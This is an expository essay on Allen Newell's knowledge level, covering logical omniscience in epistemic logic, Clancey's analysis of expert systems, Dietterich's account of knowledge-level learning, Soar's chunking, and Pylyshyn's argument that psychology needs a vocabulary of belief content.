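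The proof by colour, with 32 squares of one colour against 30 of the other, stays just as short on a larger board. The colours add no new fact about the board, since a program can work out a square's colour by checking whether the sum of its row and column numbers is even. They only make one consequence of the existing facts quick to derive. This makes a good representation seem somewhat less magical than Newell's colleagues thought, but it does not explain how a program could arrive at the idea of counting colours. Newell said that his theory defines representation and leaves the question of how to build good representations to the symbol level.

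An agent can't avoid the work of accessing its knowledge by working out everything in advance and storing the results, as Newell's chess position shows. The position takes up only 64 squares, and the rules of chess fill a few pages. But if each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 900 ways for the two players to make their next move, and about 590 trillion ways for them to make their next five. A good player works out the few that matter and ignores the rest, which is why Newell held that an agent must generate its knowledge intelligently.

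Chess also shows how strange closure can be. The rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, so by closure a child who has just learned them "knows" the answer, even though no grandmaster has worked it out.

### How much follows?

The slogan works best for the directory, because the slow search always succeeds eventually. Other programs may never reach some conclusions that follow from their data. For example, a program might be able to reason only by concluding B from "if A, then B" and A. Suppose its data are "if there is a strike, no bus runs" and "a bus is running". It follows that there is no strike, but the program will never conclude this, however long it runs.

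By the rule of closure, the program knows that there is no strike. But Newell also described what programmers mean when they say that a program lacks some knowledge, and in that sense the program lacks this knowledge. He wrote that they mean no amount of work by the program's current processes, on its current data, could lead to the right action. If somebody rearranges the processes and the program then succeeds, Newell would expect that person to have brought in some knowledge. A programmer who adds colour counting to a program that could only try a limited set of placements has therefore added knowledge by this standard, but not by closure.

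Newell offered another standard for structures that are not written in logic, such as pictures and remembered scenes. An observer should ascribe to the agent whatever the observer could know from the structure. By this standard, a grandmaster looking at a chess program's data would credit the program with more knowledge than a beginner would.

Newell did not reconcile these standards. The programmers' standard is the most useful for a machine whose internals can be inspected, because it depends on what that machine can do. But the knowledge level was meant for observers who see only behaviour, and they cannot apply that standard. They have to rely on closure, or on their own ability to draw conclusions, and accept that they will often ascribe too much knowledge to the machine.

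### Logics of knowledge

Philosophers had met the same problem in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Its usual method comes from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe can hear her yard but not see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible situations, or "worlds". The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so if Zoe hears clucking, she can rule out the two worlds without a hen but cannot tell whether there is also a dog.

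Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p". Kp is true if p is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. Zoe knows that there is a hen, because p is true in both of her remaining worlds. She doesn't know whether there is a dog, because q is true in one and false in the other.

Closure follows from this definition. Suppose she knows p and also knows that p implies q. Both are then true in every world she has left. But any world in which p and "p implies q" are true is one in which q is true, so q is true in all of them, and she knows q. This is the closure axiom:

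K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq).

A sentence that is true in every world, such as "there is a dog or there is not", is also true in all of Zoe's worlds, so she knows every truth of logic, however long and complicated. Logicians call the whole problem logical omniscience.

In a footnote, Newell cited Hintikka's book and wrote that Hintikka and Robert Moore both insist that someone can know P, and know that P implies Q, without knowing Q. This is wrong about Hintikka's formal system, which, as Jago shows, requires an agent to know every logical consequence of what it knows.

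The footnote is closer to what Hintikka wrote about the system. He granted that a person may know several things and not know something that follows from them. He called this position "indefensible", though not inconsistent, because if the person were shown the consequence by an argument he was willing to accept, it would be irrational for him to keep saying he didn't know whether it was true. Hintikka's 1962 view was therefore closer to Newell's than opposed to it. Both kept closure for an idealized knower and expected real people to fall short of it, though Hintikka used the ideal to criticize people and Newell used it to predict roughly what they would do.

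Jago thinks Hintikka's defence fails. Some sentences are too long for any physical agent to read, so there are consequences that no argument could bring a person to accept. Changing "an argument he would accept" to "a proof" makes the definition true but trivial, because it then explains closure by repeating that the consequence follows. Hintikka later changed his mind, and in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka 1989, first published in 1975) he called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken".

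His new proposal let an agent consider worlds that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. He pictured a world as an urn, and checking a sentence with words like "every" and "some" as drawing objects from it. Checking "everyone has a parent" takes two draws, because one player draws a person and the other then tries to draw one of that person's parents. In an impossible world, the contents of the urn change between draws, but too subtly for anyone to notice in so few draws. An agent who understands a sentence that takes two draws can therefore miss a consequence that takes five. This ties the limits of knowledge to the complexity of what the agent has to think through. But the rules for "and", "or" and "not" stay the same, so the agent still sees every consequence that depends on those words alone, including ones that would take a person years to check.

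### Explicit belief and awareness

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, wanted an account of belief that would suit the knowledge bases of AI programs. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), he distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds to be true, from its implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Implicit belief is therefore closed under logical consequence. To model explicit belief, he replaced complete worlds with situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, neither or both.

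This blocks the closure axiom. Suppose p means that the drivers are on strike and q means that the 8:10 will not run. In standard logic, "p implies q" is equivalent to "not p, or q". In a situation where p is both true and false, as if two news reports had disagreed, p is true, and "not p, or q" is also true because "not p" is. But q need not be true. Clara can therefore explicitly believe both premises without explicitly believing the conclusion. She can also hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, and she need not have a view about dogs she has never considered.

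This repairs the worst results of closure, but the account of Clara's mistake is odd, because she may have heard only one consistent report and not put two facts together. The logic also leaves her with too many explicit beliefs. If she believes p, she believes "p or r" for any sentence r, however long r is.

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern extended Levesque's logic in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) to cover several agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs. They also proposed a logic of awareness, based on the idea that an agent has to be aware of something before it can have beliefs about it. In its general form, each agent has a list of the sentences it is aware of, and

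explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness.

If "the 8:10 will not run" is missing from Clara's list, she believes it only implicitly. Because a list can contain any sentences, this logic can describe any failure to draw a conclusion but cannot explain why it happened. An observer who finds Clara at the bus stop can cross the sentence off her list, but he had no reason to do so before she went there. Song (2022) partly restricts what the list can contain, with a logic that uses an agent's stored beliefs to calculate what it is aware of.

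Fagin and Halpern also proposed a logic for an agent with several frames of mind. Clara might believe in the strike while she reads the news, and believe that the 8:10 is coming while she follows her morning routine. Since she never brings the two beliefs together, the contradiction does no harm. The drawback is that she may believe two things without believing them jointly, and she is still omniscient within each frame of mind. In the journal version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), they stressed that omniscience has several sources, which is a good reason to doubt that a single repair will address them all.

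None of these logics represents the 20 comparisons or the 500,000. Logicians have come closer to Newell's idea of access by defining an agent as knowing p if its own algorithm answers "yes" when asked about p. This definition fits the prime-testing program well, especially with a time limit added. But applying it requires knowing the algorithm, so an outside observer again has little evidence to work with.

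### What Newell left to logic

Newell wanted to keep logic as a tool for analysts because knowledge is separate from access. He thought any analysis of what a representation contains would be logical, even if its author denied it. The directories show why such an analysis is useful. A logical description of their contents is a long list of statements such as "Ada Smith has number 5550142". The list is the same for every directory, because the order of the entries affects only access. Writing the list also raises the question of whether a person who is not in the directory has no telephone or just isn't listed. The data alone don't settle this, and the answer depends on what the program does with a missing name.

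Logic suits a scientist who wants to say precisely what an agent knows, because its sentences and rules of inference are explicit. People get a great deal of knowledge from pictures and ordinary language, but nobody in 1980 could state the procedures they use, so Newell did not think either would serve this purpose. But he considered logic "just one of the crowd" of ways for the agent itself to store knowledge, alongside algebra, chemical notation and the data structures of existing programs. An agent has to reach large amounts of knowledge quickly and reliably, and theorem proving had often been too slow for that. Newell admired Nilsson's textbook for using logic to discuss representations, but he objected that it introduced logic together with resolution, as though the two belonged together.

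John McCarthy accepted much of this. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes had distinguished epistemological adequacy (whether a representation can express the relevant facts) from heuristic adequacy (whether a program can use it to solve problems). Newell saw that this was close to his own distinction and thought McCarthy and Hayes might call his theory a refinement of theirs. But he objected that McCarthy, in his research, treated logic as the proper form for knowledge and so failed to separate two questions: whether any adequate representation of some knowledge exists, and how to write that knowledge in logic.

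The account of their public disagreement is Newell's, and he did not give McCarthy's reasons. Others have argued for putting logic inside the machine. Reichgelt surveyed AI research on reasoning about knowledge and belief and found that most of it used some form of logic as its main representation language. One argument he reports is that logic has a clear meaning that can be determined without looking at the inference machinery. Another is that logic can express more than its rivals, which matters for a program that has been told that Pat knows either Mike's number or his address, but not which. These are good reasons to prefer logic, but they don't make proofs shorter, and a program that stores its knowledge in logic still has to find the right conclusion in time.

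## Describing expert systems and learning programs by what they know

Basden counted 328 citations of Newell's paper by May 2001, and most of the interest came more than a decade after the paper appeared. Newell had presented the knowledge level mainly as a way to predict what an agent will do. Before choosing a programming language, builders of expert systems used the knowledge level to describe what a program would have to know. Machine learning researchers used it to define what a learning program learns.

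### One diagnosis, step by step

By the mid-1980s, developers could get ready-made software for writing expert systems, but they had trouble telling which problems it suited. William Clancey, a Stanford computer scientist, blamed the terms people used. "Diagnosis" was too general, and "rule-based" described how a program was written, not what it knew. In *Heuristic Classification*, Clancey (1985) analysed twelve expert systems in detail and found that they shared a pattern of reasoning.

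Suppose MYCIN, the Stanford adviser on infections, receives data on an adult with 2,100 white cells per cubic millimetre of blood. Its knowledge links this number to a disease as follows:

| Conclusion | How it is linked to the line above |
|---|---|
| The white cell count is low | Comparison with a normal value (below 2,500 is low for an adult) |
| The patient has leukopenia | Definition: leukopenia means a low white cell count |
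| The patient is immunosuppressed | Generalization |
| The patient is a "compromised host", with weakened defences | Generalization |
| The patient has a gram-negative infection | Heuristic association |
| The patient has an *E. coli* infection | Refinement to a subtype |

The links down to "compromised host" only redescribe the patient in more general terms, and the program treats them as certain. The next link, from a kind of patient to a kind of disease, is a rule of thumb. It leaves out the causes that connect weak defences with this group of bacteria, so it can fail in a particular case. Clancey gives a simpler example from geology, the rule that goldfields flowers suggest serpentine rock. The rule omits the reason, which is that the rock's nutrients help the flowers grow. In the last step, the program narrows the group of diseases to one, often using other evidence, such as rod-shaped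 bacteria in a laboratory culture.

Clancey called the pattern heuristic classification. A program abstracts the data, matches the abstraction to a class of solutions by a rule of thumb, and refines the class. It always selects from a list drawn up in advance, so MYCIN cannot diagnose an infection not on its list. Clancey therefore advised developers to ask whether they could list all the solutions beforehand. If they can't, as in many design problems, the program has to construct a solution from parts.

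The pattern doesn't depend on how a program works through it. MYCIN used the same links, although it mainly reasoned backwards. SOPHIE III, which finds faults in electronic circuits, classifies a reading above 31 volts as high, associates the high reading with the behaviour of one module, and traces that behaviour to a faulty transistor. It is better evidence that the pattern is general than most of Clancey's cases, because it was written directly in the programming language LISP, while at least five of the twelve programs belonged to one family that shared MYCIN's rule software.

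The analysis could also expose a mistake in a program's design. GRUNDY, a model of a librarian, guesses what kind of person a reader is and recommends books to match. It stores "likes fast plots" in its description of a person, although a fast plot is a property of a book. Its author wanted it to learn better descriptions of people. Clancey pointed out that it also needed to improve its descriptions of books and its rules for matching the two, and that mixing them could hinder its learning.

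### Putting structure back

Early builders of expert systems often thought of an expert's knowledge as a stock of rules to extract and type in. This approach worked for small prototypes but failed to produce large, maintainable systems. Many builders came to think that they were creating a model of the expert's work rather than extracting existing rules. KADS, a method developed in a European research project, gave these models a standard form. Fensel and van Harmelen describe its "model of expertise", which divides knowledge into four layers.

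For the blood-count patient, the domain layer would hold medical facts, such as the link between weakened defences and certain infections. The inference layer would list the basic steps that use these facts: abstract, match and refine. The task layer would put the steps in order, and the strategic layer would determine what to do when the usual order fails, such as requesting more tests when no disease matches.

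Only the domain layer has to mention medicine, so a developer can replace the medical facts with facts about engines and keep much of the rest. A reusable description of this kind is called a problem-solving method. Examples include heuristic classification and generate-and-test. If a car won't start, a program using generate-and-test proposes a flat battery, works out that the headlights would then be dim, and checks them. If they are bright, it proposes another fault. In CommonKADS, the successor to KADS, choosing a problem-solving method replaced the strategic layer.

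It is doubtful whether such a model is still at the knowledge level, where Newell held that all agents have the same structure. Levesque wrote that there is "nothing to say about the structure" of a knowledge base considered abstractly. Clancey replied in a footnote that the content of knowledge can have structure even if the description is not about structures inside the agent. He cited Newell's remark that relationships between goals exist in an agent's knowledge, not in the structure of the system.

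This defence works well for the domain layer, because an agent can know that *E. coli* is a gram-negative bacterium however it stores the fact. It works less well for the task layer. Suppose one program abstracts all the data before it considers any disease, while another starts with the diseases. If they ask the same questions and give the same diagnoses, an outside observer cannot tell them apart, so the difference belongs to the symbol level.

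An observer can see some differences in order. The Drilling Advisor, a program for finding out why a drill has stuck, starts with general, inexpensive data, much as medical programs consider a patient's history before laboratory results. But if the agent wants to save money and knows that the later data cost more, the principle of rationality is enough to predict this order without the task layer.

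Clancey's later account of his discovery weakens the footnote. In 1985 he thought he was deriving the pattern from relationships between concepts. Looking back, he thought it better to say that he had stopped looking at concepts in isolation and started looking at how one is inferred from another. On this account, heuristic classification partly describes reasoning, so it contains more than Newell's knowledge level allows, though much less than a program. This isn't a problem for engineers, who want a plan for building a system. But the usefulness of such models only weakly supports Newell's hypothesis, because it comes partly from the structure he left out.

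### What a learning program learns

Newell later regretted that nobody had worked out the knowledge level in technical detail. Dietterich made a serious attempt to do so for learning programs. He defined what it means for a system to be predictable at the knowledge level, and then defined a system as learning at that level if a description of what it knows changes over time.

Under the second definition, the observer imagines giving the program unlimited time and memory before it acts, and ascribes knowledge to it based on what it would then do. A slow program and a fast one therefore have the same knowledge if they would eventually give the same answers. Dietterich took the idea from Newell's account of what programmers mean when they say a program lacks some knowledge.

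Each definition gives a yes or a no, which makes four combinations. Dietterich did not discuss programs that fail both tests. The other combinations give his three classes:

| Class | Predictable at the knowledge level? | Learns at the knowledge level? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level learning | yes | no | A program that judges whether objects are safe to stack |
| Determined knowledge-level learning | yes | yes | Prolog |
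| Non-determined knowledge-level learning | no | yes | ID3 |

The stacking program starts with a theory from which it can prove, slowly, whether any object can safely go on top of another. Suppose a teacher shows it a safe pair, with an upper object of volume 3 and density 2 and a lower one of volume 5 and density 4. The program proves from its theory that the pair is safe, because the upper object weighs 3 × 2 = 6 and the lower one 5 × 4 = 20. It then keeps the general form of the proof as a rule: x can go on y if

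volume(x) × density(x) < volume(y) × density(y).

From then on, the program can often replace a long proof with one comparison. But given enough time, it would have answered every question the same way before the lesson. The example led it to a shortcut but added no knowledge, so its knowledge-level description does not change.

Dietterich showed more generally that a program can learn at the knowledge level only if it receives outside input that changes its behaviour, because a program without input could, with unlimited time, have reached all its later conclusions at the start. A chess program that can search every line of play to the end, given enough time, therefore learns nothing at this level by practising against itself, even if practice turns it from a hopeless player into a champion under tournament time limits. Dietterich's definition separates new knowledge from faster access to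 existing knowledge well, but it misses much of what people want from a learning program.

Whether a program has learned at the knowledge level can also depend on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. LEX, which solves calculus problems, starts by searching blindly through the available operations. It learns from the problems it has solved when to try a given operation, such as integration by parts. An observer of the whole program sees only that it gets faster. But the part that recommends operations could make no recommendations at first, so that part, considered on its own, has learned at the knowledge level.

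Prolog, a programming language based on logic, provides a simple example of a system gaining knowledge. A user enters the statements that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. When the user asks whether Homer is mortal, Prolog answers "no", which Dietterich interprets as "not known". After the user adds that Homer is a man, Prolog answers "yes". Its knowledge has changed, and an observer who saw the new statement could have predicted the new answer, because it follows from the statements the user entered.

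Inductive learning, in which a program infers a general rule from examples, is much harder to describe. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learns this way, as do neural networks. In Dietterich's example, objects are red or black, small or large, and circular or square. ID3 first learns that a small red square is pretty and concludes that everything is pretty. It then learns that a large black square is ugly and concludes that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. Its classification of a large black circle has changed from pretty to ugly, although neither example was a circle.

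ID3's conclusions don't follow from the examples. The two examples classify only two of the eight kinds of object. Each of the other six could be pretty or ugly, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible classifications. The rule that small things are pretty and large things ugly fits the examples just as well as the rule about colour, but the two rules give different answers for a large red circle. ID3's choice of colour was arbitrary, and it can't be predicted from the principle of rationality.

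Dietterich considered ascribing extra knowledge to ID3 from the start. If it "knew" that all objects were pretty or all were ugly, the first example would prove that all were pretty. But the second example would then contradict what it knew. To do better, an observer has to look inside the program. ID3 stores its rule as a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests, and prefers the smallest tree that fits the examples. Even this doesn't settle whether ID3 will choose colour or size, because the trees for both are equally small.

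An observer might describe the preference for small trees as a belief that simple rules are usually correct. But the size of a tree depends on which features the program's author used to describe the objects, and with different features, another rule could have the smallest tree. The preference is therefore partly about how the program encodes its knowledge, which a knowledge-level description leaves out.

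This is a serious limitation, because people constantly learn by induction. If the 8:10 bus is late on three wet mornings, Clara may conclude that rain makes it late, although three mornings don't prove it. Dietterich thought researchers could either extend the principle of rationality with a theory of which conclusions are plausible, probably using probability theory, or give up looking for a method that is rational in every environment and ask where a given method works. Leslie Valiant had proposed a standard for the second approach in 1984, which was that the learner should, with high probability, reach a rule that is approximately correct. Proofs that a method meets this standard need assumptions about the environment, such as a limit on how complicated the correct rule can be.

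### How close is Soar to the ideal?

Rosenbloom and colleagues used their ideal of a perfectly intelligent, knowledge-level system to evaluate Soar, their own architecture for general intelligence. They analyzed what the design supports but gave no overall score. Their analysis covers procedural knowledge (about the system's actions), episodic knowledge (about what has happened to it) and declarative knowledge (about what is true in the world).

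Soar keeps its long-term knowledge in rules called productions. When a production's conditions match the contents of a temporary working memory, the production adds information to that memory. Some productions add preferences, for example that one action is better than another. If the preferences don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it.

Suppose a Soar program is planning Clara's journey on a wet day during a bus strike, and reaches an impasse because it has no preference between the bus and the taxi. In the resulting subgoal, it works out what would happen with each, finds that no bus is running, and produces a preference for the taxi. Soar then learns from this result by chunking. It traces the result back through the productions that led to it, collects the facts it depended on, and stores a new production that creates a preference for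 the taxi over the bus if there is a strike. The new production doesn't mention the rain, because the result didn't depend on it. In the next strike, the program can choose the taxi without reaching an impasse.

The program could already work this out, so by Dietterich's definition it has learned only at the symbol level. Dietterich argued that chunking by itself can guarantee only symbol-level learning. Soar learns only through chunking, so it is not obvious how it could learn a new fact, such as a telephone number.

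Suppose somebody shows the program Ada Smith's number, 5550142. If the program copies the number in a subgoal, Soar traces the result back to the number on display and makes it a condition of the new production. The program could then recall the number only while somebody was showing it.

Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell had found a way around this in 1987. As Dietterich describes it, the program uses the input to guide a search that reconstructs the item. In the telephone example, it could generate possible digits for each place and use the display only to prefer the right ones. When Soar traces a result back, it ignores productions that only rank options by desirability, on the grounds that they affect how efficiently a program reaches its goal but not whether the result is correct. The new production's conditions therefore don't include the display, so it can supply 5550142 whenever the program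 needs Ada's number.

The method works, but it is awkward. The display is the only reason to think that Ada's number ends in 2 and not 3, so in this case the preferences do affect whether the result is correct. In the 1989 study, Rosenbloom and colleagues concluded that Soar supports procedural knowledge adequately, as they had partly designed it to do, but that there were significant questions about episodic and declarative knowledge, which they traced mainly to Soar's reliance on chunking.

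Soar also falls short of the ideal because it can use a production only when the production's conditions match. The production that supplies Ada's number from her name does not supply her name from the number, so Soar would need another production or further processing to do that. Dietterich thought that Soar would also need a source of preferences among competing generalizations to learn by induction as ID3 does.

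### An observer's account of a system and its setting

Clancey came to doubt that knowledge is something inside a system. Clancey (1989) wrote in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* that researchers had widely agreed since the mid-1970s that a model of a problem solver should contain knowledge of the world and a procedure for using it. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, Clancey (1989) argued that knowledge is not a substance that can be stored. An observer who says what an expert knows is describing a pattern in how the expert and the surroundings interact over time.

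Clancey gave the example of tennis elbow, which nobody can explain by studying only the player's body or only the court, because it results from a long history of play. He also described a Stanford computer that crashed every autumn, when the first October rain soaked the telephone lines to Santa Cruz and flooded the machine with false signals, so replacing a circuit board would not have helped. Clancey thought that looking for an expert's knowledge in the expert's head was a similar mistake, like looking for a university among the members of its colleges. He found support in Newell's statements that no physical structure is the knowledge and that no finite structure could contain it.

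Clancey's *The knowledge level reinterpreted* (1993) added that models of reasoning are inherently brittle, whereas people reinterpret rules and procedures as they use them. Other researchers who study "situated action", or behaviour as an interaction with particular surroundings, also doubted that intelligent behaviour comes from consulting a stored description of the world.

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots, made a more radical objection. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, reports Brooks's view that knowledge-level theories too often "chase fictions". Brooks believed that engineers could produce most kinds of intelligent behaviour by connecting carefully tuned control systems and adding new ones to old ones. Neither the engineer nor the robot would need a set of concepts for describing the robot's world.

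Kirsh replies that a theory of what a system knows does not imply that the system stores this knowledge as statements or reasons from them. A designer can do the reasoning in advance and build in only the result. For example, a designer who knows that a pressed bumper means an obstacle can wire the bumper to the motor so that the robot backs away. An observer can truly say that the robot behaves as if it knew about obstacles, although it contains no statement about them. Nilsson thought this approach was severely limited, because a machine can use an explicit statement for purposes its designer never foresaw. Brooks's robots are therefore better evidence against storing knowledge as statements than against describing systems by what they know. But his practical challenge remains, since an engineer who can build a good robot without such a description may not need one.

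Clancey was right that a knowledge-level description involves an observer and a setting, and Newell's scheme includes both. But something inside the system can still correspond to the description. Newell paired an agent's knowledge with its symbol structures and the processes that use them. Deleting MYCIN's rule about compromised hosts may change its advice even though the patients and physicians are the same, in which case the cause of the change is inside the machine. Similarly, tennis elbow comes from years of play on a court, but the injury remains in the player's arm after the game, and a doctor treats it there.

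Clancey's objection is stronger against the idea that each item in an observer's description must match a separate item in the system. MYCIN has a stored rule for many of the things an observer would say it knows, because its builders entered the rules one at a time. An observer who has only watched a human expert at work has no such reason to expect a match.

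## Pylyshyn's semantic level and the argument from generalizations

Pylyshyn thought that people store their beliefs and goals in an internal code, much as MYCIN stored its rules, and that they act as they do because of what the code represents. He therefore thought psychologists should expect to find such a code inside the expert.

*Computation and cognition* (Pylyshyn, 1980) starts from the idea that computers and people are both physical systems whose behaviour we can correctly describe as the result of rules acting on symbolic representations. Pylyshyn suggested that perceiving, reasoning and acting form a natural domain, which psychologists can study in the vocabulary of symbols and programs without mentioning nerve cells. In his 1984 book, also called *Computation and Cognition*, he assigned the meanings of the symbols to a separate level.

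### Three levels and their regularities

Pylyshyn called his levels physical (or biological), symbolic (or syntactic) and semantic. He also called the top one the knowledge level. He held that each level has its own regularities, which the other levels don't explain. Pylyshyn (1998), in *What is Cognitive Science?*, gave examples from people and from an electromechanical calculator, including these:

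| Level | A regularity in people | A question about the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Alcohol slows people's reactions | Why is the printing faint? |
| Symbol | Checking a letter against a memorized list takes longer if the list is longer | Why do logarithms of large numbers take longer than logarithms of small ones, when sums do not? |
| Semantic | People come to a lecture hall because they believe there will be a talk | Does the program for the √ key always compute the square root? |

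The memorized list comes from an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people learned a few letters and then pressed a button to indicate whether another letter was among them. Each extra letter on the list added the same amount of time to their responses, whether or not the letter they were looking for was there. If people stopped when they found a match, they would check only about half the list on average for a letter that was on it, so each extra letter would add half as much time in those cases. The equal increases suggest that people go through the whole list every time, although Pylyshyn noted that disagreements persisted. This finding about people's method doesn't depend on what the letters mean, and psychologists can state it without knowing which brain cells are involved.

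A failure can have its cause at any of the levels. If a computer running an economic model makes a wrong forecast, the model may have left out some economic factor, the program may have a bug, or the power may have failed.

Pylyshyn agreed with Newell that a level is genuine only if some systems lack it. In *Computers and the Symbolization of Knowledge*, Pylyshyn (1987) argued that an electrical and mechanical description captures every regularity in a thermostat's behavior, so we lose nothing if we stop saying that it believes the room is too cold. He therefore had to show that we do lose something if we describe people without mentioning their beliefs.

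### The witness at the telephone

In the best-known example in the 1984 book, a man sees a car skid and hit a pole. He looks inside the car, runs to a telephone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the North American emergency number expects him to dial 1 again, because they assume that he thinks somebody is hurt, wants help to come, and knows that dialling 911 will bring it.

In principle, a physiologist could follow the light into his eyes and the nerve signals to his finger, and make the same prediction. But suppose there are other witnesses. One heard the crash from indoors, and another only heard about it from a child, in Spanish. One learned the emergency number at school, and another read it on the side of a police car. One presses the keys with a finger, and another uses a pencil. All of them will probably finish dialling 911, but the physiologist would need a different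 explanation for each.

The argument runs as follows:

1. People who believe the same thing and have the same goal tend to act alike, whatever physical events gave them the belief.
2. These physical events vary without limit, and they share no physical property that would pick them out. The same is true of the movements that count as calling for help.
3. A purely functional description identifies a person's internal states by their causes and effects, without saying what they are about. It also puts these cases in different classes.
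4. A scientist who uses only physical and functional descriptions can therefore account for every case and still miss what the cases have in common.
5. What they have in common is a real regularity, because it supports predictions about new cases. Psychologists therefore need a vocabulary that mentions the content of beliefs and goals.

Pylyshyn supported the argument with an example from behaviourists, psychologists whose official theories did not appeal to beliefs. They recruited volunteers with posters offering money or course credit. The wording and layout of such a poster can vary endlessly, but people come to the laboratory because of what the sentences mean. He made a similar point about his own audience, who would have stayed away if they had learned that the talk was in another room, that the announcement was a practical joke or that there was a bomb scare. They could have learned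 any of these things in countless ways.

Conversely, the same words can produce different responses in people with different beliefs. Pylyshyn liked to use two sentences in his talks: "The city councilors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence ending "because they were communists". Most listeners take "they" to mean the councilors in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. When he used the example in Florence, where the city council came mainly from the Communist Party, his listeners took "they" to mean the councilors in both.

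### Could another vocabulary do the same work?

People with the same beliefs usually act alike, but not always. A child who has learned the emergency number as "nine eleven" may look for a key marked 11. People using differently sorted telephone directories answer the same question at very different speeds. Pylyshyn could explain such cases at the symbol level, since the difference lies in how each person or directory encodes the information. But the semantic regularity then holds only where the encoding makes little difference to what people do.

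One of Pylyshyn's own examples also suggests that physical descriptions can capture more generalizations than he allowed. Yellow light may have a single wavelength of 580 nanometres or be a mixture of wavelengths such as 530 and 650. Either kind looks orange when mixed with red light. Pylyshyn concluded that the law of colour mixing relates how lights look, not their wavelengths. But the two yellow lights look the same because they have the same effect on the three kinds of colour receptor in the eye. A physiologist can therefore state the law in terms of receptors, without mentioning how anything looks. In the same essay, Pylyshyn called the laws of colour mixture in vision "immutable properties of the visual system". So an unlimited variety of physical causes is not enough to make content necessary, because the causes may all have the same physical effect on the system.

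Nobody knows of a bottleneck like this for learning that someone is hurt. Pylyshyn's better example is people who look for ships in aerial photographs. Ships come in many sizes and look different depending on the season, the light and the surroundings, so they rarely have a fixed visual "signature". Expert interpreters can find barely visible ships because they know that ships tend to be near docks and that a rectangular projection from the shore may be a dock. The photographs share no obvious physical property that an expert's eye could detect directly.

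A sufficiently abstract functional description is a more serious rival. Suppose that however the witness learns about the accident, he ends up with the same internal expression, X17, and that he has another expression, X23, for what he knows about the telephone. Suppose also that his mental program contains the rule "if X17 and X23, do D4", where D4 is the routine that dials the number. A psychologist could then state the regularity using only the shapes of the expressions, without mentioning accidents or help. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, considers whether references to such "uninterpreted formulae" could replace references to representations in the theory that Pylyshyn shared with the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

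It seems that they could for a single person. Pylyshyn's theory implies that such a description exists, because he held that thinking works on the form of symbols. Doing this for several people at once is harder, because another witness may have the expression Y5 where the first has X17. The psychologist could put the two expressions in the same class because people acquire both on learning of an accident, and both lead people to call for help. But "learning of an accident" and "calling for help" already describe events by their content, and replacing them with physical descriptions brings back the endless list.

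She could try to match X17 with Y5 using only each one's relations to other expressions in the same head. But no two people believe exactly the same things, so the relations will differ slightly and she will have to decide how much difference to ignore. Describing people by content raises a similar difficulty. Campbell reports the philosopher Stephen Stich's argument that everyday descriptions of beliefs sort psychological states too finely for some explanations and too coarsely for others.

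Campbell also criticizes the claim that people can respond to a property that appears in no physical law, such as being an accident, only because they represent it. He warns that even if theories with representations predict better, the reason may be that people are bad at constructing theories without them. This is a fair limit on Pylyshyn's argument. Psychologists who give up content do lose generalizations, because nobody has another vocabulary that picks out the same cases, but that doesn't show that no such vocabulary could exist. The vocabulary of content also has a practical advantage, because a bystander can use it to predict the last digit without having heard of X17.

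### How a belief can move a finger

King Arthur's knights went looking for the Holy Grail, and any explanation of their travels has to mention the Grail, whether or not it existed. But something that doesn't exist can't cause anyone to travel, and Pylyshyn accepted the usual assumption that only physical things can be causes. Long before there were computers, philosophers were puzzled by how a person's behavior can depend on what their beliefs are about.

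His answer was that physical symbols encode the content of the belief, and the physical form of the symbols drives the process. He illustrated this with a short inference. Suppose you know that John is married to either Mary or Susan, and then find out that he is not married to Susan. You conclude that he is married to Mary. The inference has the form

P or Q; not Q; therefore P.

A machine can make this inference with no information about John or marriage. It looks for an expression made of two parts joined by "or", and for another made of "not" followed by a copy of the second part. If it finds both, it writes down the first part. Every step depends on the shapes of the expressions, which in a computer are patterns of voltage, so the machine needs only ordinary physical causes. But the result also makes sense in terms of what the expressions mean, because whenever the first two are true,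 the one the machine writes down is also true.

On this account, the witness has internal expressions for the accident and the emergency number, and processes that respond to their form eventually move his finger. Similarly, the knights had an expression for the Grail even if the Grail did not exist. Pylyshyn regarded the computer as proof that such a system is possible. Physical laws govern everything a medical program does, yet people can also coherently describe it as inferring a diagnosis from what it knows about symptoms.

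One might object that the meaning of P doesn't affect what the machine does, since the machine would copy P just the same if it meant that the kettle was on. Campbell interprets the inputs and outputs of one set of circuits both as sentences and as binary numbers, and the circuits behave the same way under either interpretation. Pylyshyn came close to conceding the point when he wrote that a computer "does not 'know' anything about the outside world" and has only its codes to work with, though eleven years earlier he had said that the behaviour of such machines depends on the knowledge encoded in them.

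The two statements are compatible if form causes the behavior on each occasion, while content identifies what many occasions have in common. Pylyshyn made a similar point about economics. A payment's physical effects depend on whether it is a mark on paper or a code sent over a network, but the law of supply and demand holds for payments in any form. This comparison won't satisfy anyone who thinks that meaning must itself be a cause, but the argument from generalizations concludes only that psychologists can't state certain regularities without mentioning content.

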